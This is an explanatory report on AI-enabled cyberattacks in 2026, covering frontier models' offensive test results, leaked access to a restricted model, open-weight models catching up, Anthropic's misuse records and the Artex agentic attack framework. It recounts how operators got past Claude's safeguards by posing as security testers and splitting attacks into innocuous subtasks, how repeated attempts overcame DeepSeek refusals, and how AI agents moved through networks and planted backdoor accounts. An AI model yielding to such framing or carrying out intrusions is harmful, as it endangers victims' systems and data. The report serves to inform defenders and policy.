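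Opus 4.8 is weaker than the Mythos models but still useful to an attacker. Epoch AI's collection of benchmarks includes a set of complete attack scenarios written by the security company Irregular. Mythos 5 finished 36.7 per cent of its runs, Mythos Preview 29.2 per cent and Opus 4.8 16.6 per cent. Passing a request from Mythos 5 to Opus 4.8 therefore cuts the success rate by a little more than half on this test, and any further protection depends on Opus 4.8's own safeguards.

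In April Anthropic restricted who could use Mythos Preview. By the autumn it was mostly restricting what people could do with such models, and making exceptions for those it had vetted. In October it opened three tiers of access for security professionals, who can apply to use its most capable models with fewer blocks.

OpenAI faced the same problem with its Astra models. In August 2026 it said it could not rule out that the first of them would reach its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. A model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

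In a later post on Astra's safeguards, OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have slightly better than even odds of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers higher risk. Even so, an 8.5 per cent failure rate is high enough that refusals can't be the only safeguard.

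The UK tests at the end of the year removed some of the doubt left by the April results. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, with the security firm SpecterOps. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved the network in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per run, and GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, Constantin reports. Both successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer".

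An outside evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found clearer limits. The model averaged 100 per cent on individual challenges in network attack and in finding and exploiting flaws, but it did not succeed against fully hardened targets. It scored 52 per cent at evading detection, one point more than GPT-5.6 Sol. If that holds for real networks, the newer models have become much better at getting through a network but not much harder to notice, which helps companies that have someone watching the alerts.

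The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results on 1 December with a post by Peter Haigh, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to the summary in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the agency assessed that the latest models could possibly, "perhaps likely", compromise a proportion of British company networks, particularly those that fall short of its security standards. It warned against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today, and expected that defenders could probably detect such attacks. But it told organisations that any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date, and that they should install fixes on internet-facing systems within hours.

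### Getting in without permission

Bloomberg reported on 21 April that a group had gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview. The access began with a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors, according to Fortune (2026). The group guessed where the model was located from details of Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup. The Next Web reports that the members met in a private Discord channel devoted to unreleased AI models and gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

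The group told Bloomberg that it gained access on 7 April, the day of the announcement. According to a Tech Brew (2026) headline, this was before CISA, the US government's cyber defence agency, had the model. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access affected its own systems or went beyond the contractor's environment.

According to Bloomberg, the group did not use the model for attacks, but that depended on who happened to get in. As in Peter Williams's sale of Trenchant's exploits, the weak point was someone with legitimate access, though Williams was looking for buyers. Anthropic could close accounts, but the group still had access two weeks later.

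Resold accounts are a more ordinary route. The NCSC already attributes part of this autumn's rise in AI-assisted attacks to access from illegal resellers. Most resellers can probably offer only a public model with its safeguards on. An account stolen from a vetted security professional would be worth much more to an attacker, because fewer requests are blocked. Expanding the vetted programmes helps defenders but also creates more such accounts to steal.

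A competitor can also copy some of a model's ability by asking it a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, including Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Restricting Mythos Preview to about fifty organisations made this harder, and Fable 5's safeguards should withhold many of the answers most useful for attacks. The estimate of how soon open-weight models catch up needs no separate adjustment for copying, because the measured delay already includes any help that copying gives their makers.

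The worst case would be theft of the model's weights, the files needed to run it, because Anthropic could not cut off the thief's access. When Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers in 2023, someone posted them publicly within about a week. The Glasswing partners didn't receive Mythos's weights, so a thief would have to break into Anthropic or one of the cloud companies that run the model, or recruit someone who works there. A state intelligence service could do that and pay for the chips to run the model more easily than a ransomware affiliate could. There is no public sign that anyone has stolen the weights.

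### How far behind are open-weight models?

For most attackers, an open-weight model is the most likely way to get this capability without the developer monitoring its use. AISI estimated in July that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months. It matched each open model to the closed models that performed about as well and compared their release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from February on the puzzle-like tasks, a delay of four months. On the simulated networks it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a delay of nearly seven months.

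AISI trusts the shorter figure more because it had many puzzles and only a few networks. But the networks are more like the intrusions a company would worry about. AISI couldn't tell whether the open models stalled on the networks because they lacked the attack skills or because they struggled to follow a long plan. If the problem was planning, a good agentic offensive framework such as Artex might partly compensate for it. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so its estimate of the delay may be slightly too long.

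Price and safeguards did little to limit the use of these models. A full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but a few repeat attempts overcame the refusal.

AISI warned that its estimate might not hold for a jump as large as Mythos Preview's. Models released since then allow a rough check of the estimate.

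| Who could use a model of roughly this ability | From | Time after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Glasswing partners | Some weeks before 7 April 2026 | None |
| The unauthorised group | 7 April | None |
| OpenAI's customers, through GPT-5.5 | April | Weeks at most |
| The public, through Fable 5 with safeguards | 9 June | Two months |
| Anyone, through Kimi K3, which finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts | July | Under four months |
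| Anyone, through Kimi K3.1 Pro, which equalled Mythos 5 on three new test networks | November | About seven months |

Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with Mythos 5 about five months after Mythos 5 was released. Mythos 5 is modestly better than Mythos Preview, so judging by tests like these, the capability Mythos Preview had in April probably stayed restricted for no more than seven months. Kimi K3 could already do some of the same things in July, though less reliably. The jump in capability therefore doesn't seem to have lengthened the delay, but the evidence covers only two models from one company and a handful of simulated networks.

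OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one of similar ability would appear between mid-March and mid-June 2027. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC expects comparable capability in open models during 2027. Such a model could come later if Chinese developers stop publishing their best models or can't get enough chips, or sooner if the delay keeps shrinking as it did between 2025 and mid-2026.

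At AISI's February doubling time of 4.7 months, a model four to seven months behind can handle tasks only about a third to a half as long as a frontier model can. Attackers with open models are therefore at a disadvantage at any given moment. But companies' defences don't improve every few months, so last spring's frontier model may be enough to breach them.

### Was the head start worth it?

The developer Simon Willison supported the restriction on the day of the announcement. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), he accepted Anthropic's argument that the software industry needed time to prepare. The fixes to OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux show how developers can use such time. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April, attackers could have started looking for those flaws on the same day as the people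 who had to fix them.

However, finding flaws is faster than fixing them. Anthropic reported finding thousands of flaws but gave no total for those fixed. Many had no fix available yet, so for these it published only a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint that lets it prove later what it had found. The model can search many programs at once, but somebody still has to confirm each flaw, write a fix that doesn't break anything and persuade users to install it. The funding was also uneven, with Anthropic offering up to 25 times as much in credits for using its model as it gave in cash to open-source security organisations, although partners could use some of those credits to write fixes.

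By the autumn, the large software makers were fixing flaws much faster. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that major providers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Not all of this was due to Glasswing, since other AI models were also searching for flaws. Each fix also adds to what companies have to install.

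Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, thinks this favours attackers. Martin reports that Chismon cited security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' problems are political. At the furniture wholesaler, taking the web shop offline on a Friday to install an update means lost sales and an argument with the sales manager. Even with a better model, the wholesaler still faces that argument, whereas an attacker can use the model without one.

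Most companies were also outside the programme. This hardly matters for flaws in Windows or a major browser, because the fixes reach everyone. It matters more for the wholesaler's web shop, which may run on add-ons from a tiny developer that no Glasswing partner had reason to check. It also matters more for reused passwords and badly separated networks, which no software maker can fix. The wholesaler could have looked for these weaknesses itself if it had had access to Mythos Preview and staff who knew how to use it.

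Even so, the argument for giving companies outside the programme immediate access is weak, because they waited only two months for Fable 5. Attackers waited between just under four and seven months for an open model whose use no developer monitors. The delay was a reasonable trade if the partners used it to fix widely used software. But it does little against the attacks companies have faced so far. The AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC has seen since September exploited no new weaknesses, so more time to find unknown flaws would probably not have protected the victims.

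## What Anthropic's records show about the attackers who use AI

The victim of an intrusion can usually see what the attackers did, but not which tools helped them. The maker of a closed AI model can read what attackers asked the model to do, though it often can't tell what happened afterwards. Since November 2025 Anthropic has published records of a Chinese spying campaign, 832 banned accounts and a group of notable cases from 2026. These records cover people Anthropic caught, nearly all of whom used Claude.

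### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) explains how GTG-1002 used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against roughly 30 targets, including companies and government agencies. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days tracing it, banning accounts as it found them.

The operators got past Claude's safeguards by claiming to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. They also built a framework that split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, such as checking whether a password worked. Most of the tools the framework ran were free testing programs that any attacker could download.

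People chose the targets and approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen credentials to go further into a network, and the final choice of data to take. Claude did nearly everything else, which Anthropic estimates was 80 to 90 per cent of the work. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and exploiting it, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

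Only "a handful" of the intrusions succeeded. If that means about five, the success rate was roughly one in six. Claude also listed credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check all its findings. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outside researchers questioned the 90 per cent figure, according to an Ars Technica article listed in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1263*, which also lists a CyberScoop article on how much human work the campaign still needed. The doubts are reasonable. Anthropic inferred the percentage from the volume and timing of requests, and it doesn't define a unit of tactical work or say whether the human share includes building the framework. Its report also contains no network addresses or file fingerprints that other companies could search for in their logs.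 The low success rate and the false results are easier to believe because they weaken the report's main claim.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes in more detail how the group moved through a victim's systems. Claude exploited a flaw in a public-facing web server, found keys and tokens stored on internal systems, and used them to move through the victim's cloud network, much as NotPetya spread using reused administrator passwords. Claude then gathered tens of thousands of internal records, and a person directed the final download.

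### What held these attackers back

GTG-1002 apparently copied data but destroyed nothing, possibly because it needed to stay hidden. It still needed to stay hidden after the first theft. Anthropic found signs that the operators then handed their access to other teams, who could use it only until the victims shut them out. In one example, Claude created an extra account in a victim's database so that the group could return.

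Claude needed a person's permission to attack a system or take data. This wasn't necessarily a form of oversight, because someone had to check Claude's results and the operators wanted to judge which data was worth having. Anthropic doesn't mention any kind of organisation that the group avoided or any rule that protected victims. The group's restraint probably came from the needs of spying. If so, it would last only as long as the group's orders were to spy.

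The need for secrecy also does little to protect bystanders' privacy, because it gives attackers a reason to keep their victims' systems running but not to limit whose data they collect. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage operation, GTG-20006, that compromised at least three companies providing guest Wi-Fi to hotels. The operators were particularly interested in people connected with Ukraine, but their servers received other guests' traffic too. They also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

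Criminals who make their money from extortion have less need to hide. Anthropic banned several groups of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, the data thieves who stole Salesforce customers' records in 2025. One affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Others stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology company and posted it on a public website to pressure the company to pay. Thieves in such cases use customers' data as leverage, so their desire to be paid leads them to do more harm to bystanders.

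The attacker who showed the least restraint was a lone French-speaking hacktivist, GTG-50029, who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The hacktivist tracked 42 targets and got inside at least 14. One result was a set of dark-web sites where anyone could search by name for people affiliated with a political movement. The hacktivist also tampered with a victim's backups so that restoring them would have reinfected the system. An attacker who wants to expose people publicly has no reason to stay hidden, and doesn't have to worry about losing a ransom payment.

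The hacktivist ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a paid AI service. ShinyHunters affiliates spent about three weeks attacking other organisations with a key stolen from one victim. A company that leaves such a key exposed may pay for attacks on others, and the activity will appear to come from its account. A Russian-speaking criminal, GTG-50020, also used stolen keys and wanted access to an unreleased Claude model. That attacker targeted about thirty AI companies in roughly four days but never reached the model.

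### The study of 832 accounts

The cases above are unusual, and Anthropic says that the ones it published in 2026 aren't typical. Guru and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, studied a broader group of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found these accounts. The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to match the user's actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, so the group isn't a random sample of all banned accounts.

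They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, made up of three parts:

- **Threat, up to 35 points:** the user's intent, technical skill and efforts to avoid detection.
- **Vulnerability, up to 35 points:** how far the model could enable the harm, with more points for interfaces that make automation easier.
- **Impact, up to 30 points:** the actual or potential consequences.

A traditional risk formula multiplies such factors, so a zero on any one makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues added them instead, so that a person who had built working malware but had no known victim would still stand out. The score therefore measures how worrying someone's use of Claude was. It doesn't predict whether an attack would succeed, and a rise in the average score doesn't necessarily mean more victims.

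Most of these people used Claude to prepare for attacks. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67.3 per cent) used it to write malware, and 64.7 per cent used it to disguise code or files to evade security software. Only 54 (6.5 per cent) used it for lateral movement, which means moving through a victim's network. Others may have done this without Claude. Someone who wrote malware with Claude and then worked by hand, or with another company's model, would appear in the study only as a malware writer.

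The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Lateral movement was the best single marker of a high score, though this may be partly because it is one of the most heavily weighted activities in the scoring.

#### Why skill predicted so little

Users' technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of their score. Skill was left out of the score for this comparison, since it would otherwise have been compared partly with itself. The correlation was r = 0.28, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in skill therefore account for about 8 per cent (0.28 squared) of the variation in the rest of the score.

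Anthropic's explanation is that what people asked Claude to do mattered more than how much they knew. Someone with modest skills can ask for help inside a live network, and an expert may want only a routine script. GTG-1002 scored the maximum of 100 but used 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many. It stood out because its framework linked those techniques into one operation that Claude could mostly run by itself.

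The way Anthropic found and chose the accounts may also have weakened the correlation. A beginner who asked a few clumsy questions probably left too little detail to be included in the study. A very skilled attacker may have hidden the purpose of the requests well enough to avoid a ban, or used an open-weight model, whose use Anthropic can't see. Most of these missing people would be low in both skill and risk or high in both, so including them would have made the correlation stronger.

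Claude graded each user's skill from their prompts and use of tools, and errors in those grades would also tend to lower the correlation. The figure is decent evidence that skill was a poor guide to risk among the people Anthropic caught and could describe, but it can't establish that a novice using Claude is as dangerous as an expert using it.

#### The rise from 33 to 56 per cent

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. The authors accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. If Anthropic got better at spotting people using Claude inside live networks, more of them would appear in the second half even if their true number had stayed the same.

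The attackers' behaviour changed much less than their ratings. Searching for user accounts on a compromised system became 8.9 per cent more common and automated data theft 6.2 per cent more common, while developing malware and other tools fell by 12 per cent. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves. These changes fit the authors' view that attackers are moving from preparation towards live operations, but they are small compared with the 1.7-fold rise in the share of accounts rated medium or higher. That share possibly rose so much because many accounts were close to the line between low and medium, so a small rise in scores moved a lot of them across it.

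The study also can't show how common any of this is among attackers in general, because it doesn't include people who escaped detection or never used Claude. It ended in March 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and the strongest open-weight models came out. The low figure for lateral movement in particular may already understate its use by attackers today.

### A public ledger of attacks

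*AI Hacking Incidents*, a published ledger by the security writer Daniel Miessler, lists 289 attacks from January 2023 to 17 November 2026 in which attackers used AI, or credible evidence suggests they did. It separates cases where AI only assisted a person from those where AI carried out some of the attack itself.

| Year | Reported attacks | AI carried out some of the attack | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
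| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

The ledger grades each case by the evidence that AI played a part. In the 146 confirmed cases, the model's maker, the victim, a government or the main investigator says that it did and has evidence. Another 110 are rated strong, usually because a security firm inferred AI use from traces such as code that looked machine-written. The other 33 are suspected. A confirmed case need not be a successful attack or even a network intrusion; one is an attempt to imitate the voice of the chief executive of LastPass, a password manager company.

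Miessler warns on the site that the ledger counts published reports, which "show what got noticed and written up". More investigators are now looking for AI, and AI companies publish more about misuse than they did in 2023, so the totals would have risen even if attackers had changed nothing. Only 57 of the 289 cases have reports from two or more independent publishers. The ledger also draws on the AI companies' own disclosures, so it isn't a fully independent check on Anthropic's figures.

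The ledger's figure of 45 per cent is higher than the 6.5 per cent in Anthropic's study at least partly because the two measure different things and companies tend to write up their most striking cases. A banned account that only asked for help with malware rarely gets its own report. But publicity alone can't easily explain the ledger's rise from none of 27 cases in 2024 to 79 of 177 in 2026, because an AI system that broke into networks by itself would have been big news in 2024 too.

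Miessler also keeps an index of free AI attack frameworks. *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026) counted 154, of which 14 had so far turned up in real attacks by 26 different groups. Seven of the frameworks had links to confirmed breaches. A few, such as Artex, have spread to several kinds of attacker.

### Is skill what limits criminals?

One heading in Anthropic's 2026 report reads, "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers." CyberScoop made much the same claim in its headline, *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. Even if true, this matters less if most criminals already had the skill they needed.

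Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, make the best case that they weren't. They searched the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of underground forums for discussions of AI between November 2022 and 10 December 2025, and found 97,895 threads. They sorted these by computer and read about 3,200 closely, and one of the researchers read more than 20,000 further discussions.

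Attackers showed plenty of interest in AI, but there was little sign that it helped beginners break into anything. Sellers advertised chatbots supposedly built for crime, but buyers rarely described any success with them. People who appeared to be the developers of one such product eventually admitted that it was only an unrestricted chatbot. AI saved experienced programmers time on ordinary coding. Beginners did better with ready-made scripts, which worked and were already cheap or free.

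One user posted a way to get malware past Windows' built-in antivirus program with the help of the Chinese model DeepSeek. Another dismissed it, replying that if this was the future of malware, defenders could work an hour a day.

On this account, writing code was never the main obstacle for criminals, who also have to manage servers and customers and turn the proceeds into usable money without attracting the police. Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion of using AI agents for this work. Newcomers also want to belong to a group and learn from others in it, which a chatbot doesn't offer. AI made more difference in spam websites, social media bots and romance scams, where criminals already relied on automation and earned very little from each victim or page.

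They also found that safeguards worked better than their reputation. From late 2024, forum members complained that ways around them were hard to find and often stopped working within days. Some switched to open-weight models, but found them slower and much less capable.

The study covers forums that are open to anyone, which limits what it can show about threats to companies. The groups behind the most damaging intrusions tend to work in private, and the authors say they can't see invitation-only groups or larger threat actors. They argue that if AI had transformed those groups, related tools and guides would probably have reached the public forums. The argument is plausible for tools that people want to sell, but weaker for a method that makes money only while few others know about it.

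#### What has dated since 2025

The finding about open-weight models is the most out of date. When data collection stopped in December 2025, criminals who wanted to avoid a company's safeguards had to use a much weaker model. By November 2026 they could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was roughly as capable as Claude Mythos 5.

Hughes and colleagues also found no credible account of criminals using AI to discover new flaws. Anthropic has since described GTG-10007, a group of Chinese-speaking operators whose automated research on network equipment produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Two of the operators were undergraduates but not beginners, since both were studying computer engineering and one had interned at a security company.

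Evidence from 2026 partly supports the sceptics' view of how ordinary criminals work. The security company Rapid7 concluded in *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (June 2026) that criminals mostly used AI to speed up routine tasks and had not adopted fully autonomous attacks as expected. Sophos, another security company, has seen more underground posts since January from people looking to hire or team up with AI specialists. They wouldn't need to advertise for expertise if AI had made it unnecessary, so finding a capable partner still seems to be a constraint, although the expertise they want has changed.

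OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) describes one attacker who used both autonomous AI attacks and manual ones. The attacker chose DeepSeek because other companies' safeguards had blocked similar misuse. The autonomous attacks failed at authentication barriers, while the manual attacks succeeded in stealing data. This is only one case, from July, but it suggests that ordinary login controls could still stop an AI agent even where a determined person might get around them.

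The June and July findings predate the autumn rise in AI-assisted attacks, so they are better evidence about criminals in mid-2026 than about criminals now.

#### Where the money comes in

The sceptics and Anthropic agree that, in the cases Anthropic studied, people still chose the targets and worked out how to make money from what they stole. Anthropic argues in its report that AI lowers the cost of each attack but leaves the possible payoff about the same, so attackers can profit from targets that weren't worthwhile before. The furniture wholesaler could be one of them. If breaking in used to take a skilled person several days, the ransom may not have justified the effort, but a few hours of an AI agent's time might cost less than a hundred dollars.

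The thief would still have to negotiate with the wholesaler, collect the payment and launder it. A gang that can break into ten times as many companies but handle only twice as many ransoms might choose the most profitable victims and leave the rest alone. It might also sell the access it doesn't need, or publish the data of companies it has no time to negotiate with. Nobody has good public figures on which happens more often. A shortage of launderers limits the gang's income, but it doesn't necessarily limit the number of companies it harms. WannaCry, for example, earned very little but disrupted hospitals across England.

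This limit applies only to attackers who want money. GTG-1002 wanted information and the hacktivist wanted to expose political opponents, so neither needed a launderer. A state that sets out to destroy data doesn't need one either. For these attackers, skilled labour may well have been the tighter limit, and that is the limit AI relaxes most directly.

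## Artex, a free attack framework used by spies and criminals

Artex is an agentic attack framework that anyone could download for free from August 2026. It greatly reduces the skilled labour an intrusion needs. Its developer tried to withdraw it after about two months, but other people already had copies. By the end of November, thieves, Chinese spies and North Korean state hackers had all used it, and government agencies in four countries had warned about it and similar tools.

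### From release to withdrawal

An account called Autumn-27 published Artex on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, according to *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026). News reports identify the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer. Officials and experts told the New York Times that the developer released Artex as a tool for defenders and that hackers then adapted it, according to a summary of the newspaper's account in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026).

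Attackers began using Artex within weeks. In September, one used it against the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), which looks for security flaws and warns the people affected. *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), published by the security firm CrowdStrike on 7 October, described a campaign that had stolen data from South Korean financial institutions. The next day, the developer posted a statement on GitHub saying that malicious actors had abused the tool and denying any responsibility for their crimes. The developer eventually took the code down.

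Nine days after that statement, a Chinese espionage group began using Artex against more than 200 organisations. On 13 November the FBI warned that the framework was still spreading through modified and archived copies and a commercial version. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike* (2026), which summarises reporting by BleepingComputer, says Artex became proprietary after attackers had used it, so the "withdrawal" may have been partly a switch from a free product to a paid one. At the end of November, YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) reported that one copy contained a backdoor, a hidden way in for whoever planted it.

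The security company Censys found more than 1,600 Artex control consoles exposed to the internet. Some probably belong to legitimate testers, but Censys can't see consoles behind a firewall, where a careful attacker would put one.

### How the framework divides the work

According to KIberblick's *ARTEX* (2026), Artex has a main agent that coordinates planning agents, which decide what to try next, and worker agents, which carry it out. All of them share a record of goals, established facts and findings. If one approach fails, the planning agents read the record and choose another.

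In an attack on the furniture wholesaler, one agent might examine the web shop while another examines the suppliers' login page. If the first finds a password in an old file, the password goes into the shared record, and the second can try it on the login page. A person working alone would have to remember the password and think to try it there. The agents can also work on many companies at once, with a separate record for each.

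The operator gives Artex a goal in ordinary words. Artex has no AI model of its own, so it sends the goal and the current state of the attack to an outside model, which replies with the next step. Nearly any capable language model can do this, and the operator can switch models without rewriting the framework. According to the FBI alert that Greig quotes, Artex works with Claude, OpenAI's GPT models, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi.

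DeepSeek models were the most common in the attacker-controlled copies that investigators examined. The FBI attributed this to the models' reasonable ability, low price and "lack of observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing" (authorised attacks that test a company's security). If a model's maker blocks Artex's requests, the operator may therefore just switch to a different model. An old copy of Artex can also become more capable whenever someone releases a better model, without any change to its code.

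In one intrusion, Artex's planning agents alone read about 1.4 billion tokens, roughly 14 times the 100 million that AISI allowed Mythos Preview for each attempt at The Last Ones. Much of this was probably repeated material, since agents tend to reread their notes before each step. With a cheap model, the operator may not care about the waste.

### The Vapor Panda campaign

The fullest account of Artex in use is CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), published on 29 October. Vapor Panda is CrowdStrike's name for a Chinese espionage group that has mainly attacked governments, think tanks and energy companies since 2021. Over 11 days from 17 October, CrowdStrike watched a single Artex control server attack organisations in at least 14 countries.

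The evidence is unusually direct because the server sometimes exposed the attackers' tools, target lists and transcripts of what the agents had done. CrowdStrike recovered some of the transcripts, but no government or victim had publicly confirmed its findings when Bot Mutiny reviewed them in early November.

Headlines about the campaign tended to give the number of targets, which was far larger than the number of known victims. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) gives these figures:

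- **Targets:** more than 200 organisations.
- **Confirmed victims:** nine organisations, where CrowdStrike saw the attackers at work after they had broken in.
- **Others probed for passwords:** at least 12 organisations, where the attackers tried common passwords on many accounts or searched for exposed credentials.

Nine victims out of 200 targets is 4.5 per cent. The number of victims could well be higher, since CrowdStrike had only partial records from one server. Trent (2026), in *ARTEX at Scale*, cites unspecified press comments that roughly 70 per cent of targets showed confirmed or "moderate-confidence" evidence of intrusion. That would be about 140 organisations. Nine is the safer figure to use as a minimum unless someone explains what counted as moderate confidence.

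Most of the targets were ones a spy service would want. They included foreign ministries on several continents, the presidency and prime minister's office of a European country, and telecoms companies in the United States, Belgium and the Philippines. The attackers got deep into the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries and probably into a third, and compromised an interior ministry in the Middle East. Other companies targeted included American ones in pharmaceuticals, semiconductors, defence, nuclear energy and finance.

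#### What the human operator did

A person directed the agents and stepped in at important points, for example to order them to leave a way back into a web server or extract administrators' passwords. These orders appear in the transcripts in Chinese, labelled "human instruction" and stamped with Chinese time. The agents worked out how to follow them, tried several approaches at once and switched when one failed.

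The operator also supplied information that the agents didn't have. In an attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave them a file taken from a mail server four years earlier, in 2022. It contained authentication keys that probably nobody had changed since. An agent used the keys to impersonate an administrator and read people's mail. The AI did the technical work, but it depended on a person who had kept the file and knew how it could be used.

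At a global pharmaceutical company, the operator told the agents to look for Windows machines without Falcon, CrowdStrike's endpoint detection and response (EDR) software. EDR software records activity on company machines, raises alerts and can isolate a machine. CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in reporting that attackers avoid its product, but the instruction still makes sense, because any attacker would rather work on unmonitored machines than try to defeat the software.

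GTG-1002 had used a similar division of labour a year earlier against about 30 targets. Vapor Panda's campaign had roughly seven times as many, and CrowdStrike says the operator ran several intrusions at once. The firm thinks Artex let a small team gain more footholds in less time but didn't change the group's mission.

#### Spies who can afford to be noticed

Published accounts of Vapor Panda describe spying and backdoors but no destruction. Artex makes a lot of noise, so the usual explanation, that spies have to stay hidden, fits poorly with the choice of tool. Joe Lin, chief executive of the American offensive cyber firm Twenty, told Nextgov/FCW that Artex users gain speed but are "trading off on stealth".

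In *ARTEX Intrusions*, Huntress, a company that monitors networks for its customers, describes more than 270 commands in an hour. Trent gives a rate of more than 1,500 an hour for Vapor Panda, compared with a historical maximum of about 40 for a person typing. Even the Huntress figure is nearly seven times that maximum.

A group that attacks 200 organisations at once can still succeed if most of them notice. This may weaken the protection that spies' need for secrecy has given victims, because operators who expect to lose access within days have less reason to be careful with a victim's systems. There is no evidence yet that Vapor Panda behaved this way.

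### The other users

Public accounts of Artex attacks often contain two claims: that the attacker used Artex and that a particular group was responsible. The evidence for one claim can be much stronger than the evidence for the other.

| Target | Attacker | Evidence that the tool was Artex |
|---|---|---|
| ConnectWise, October | Storm-0940, a Chinese state-backed group, according to Microsoft | Microsoft's investigation |
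| South Korean financial institutions | Unknown, apparently a Chinese speaker | CrowdStrike's study of the attacker's servers |
| DIVD, September | Nobody named | DIVD's own statement |
| European Commission, October | Nobody named | News reports |
| CIA, FBI and US Agriculture Department | "Most likely" hackers tied to China | Officials' accounts to the New York Times |
| Five Swiss organisations, November | Unknown | None: the agency gave Artex only as an example of such tools |

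ConnectWise makes software for managing computers. Arghire (2026), in *China APT Uses AI Pentest Tool Artex in ConnectWise Attacks*, reports that the campaign targeted hundreds of organisations and gained privileged access in some of them. According to Bureau of AI's *Microsoft said Chinese and North Korean state hackers*, the campaign allowed attempts to sign in to more than 2,250 organisations' Microsoft 365 accounts. That figure counts attempts rather than break-ins, but it is large for one compromised supplier. Even if the furniture wholesaler had never bought anything from ConnectWise, it could be exposed if the local firm that looks after its computers used ConnectWise software.

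Microsoft has also named several other state groups as Artex users, including the Chinese group Salt Typhoon and two North Korean ones.

#### Thieves

Amazon's security researchers found groups with links to China using Artex to steal the keys that give access to paid AI models. The groups then used the stolen keys to run the AI that searched for more keys, so their victims paid the running costs that normally limit AI attacks. A separate campaign used live deepfake video to try to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges.

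These look like crimes for money, though a link to China doesn't establish whether anyone worked for the state. The South Korean case is equally unclear, because the attacker stole data from financial institutions, which either a thief or a spy might want. According to related reporting listed by Bot Mutiny, the attacker used Claude agents as well as Artex and left records of Claude sessions in folders that researchers could open.

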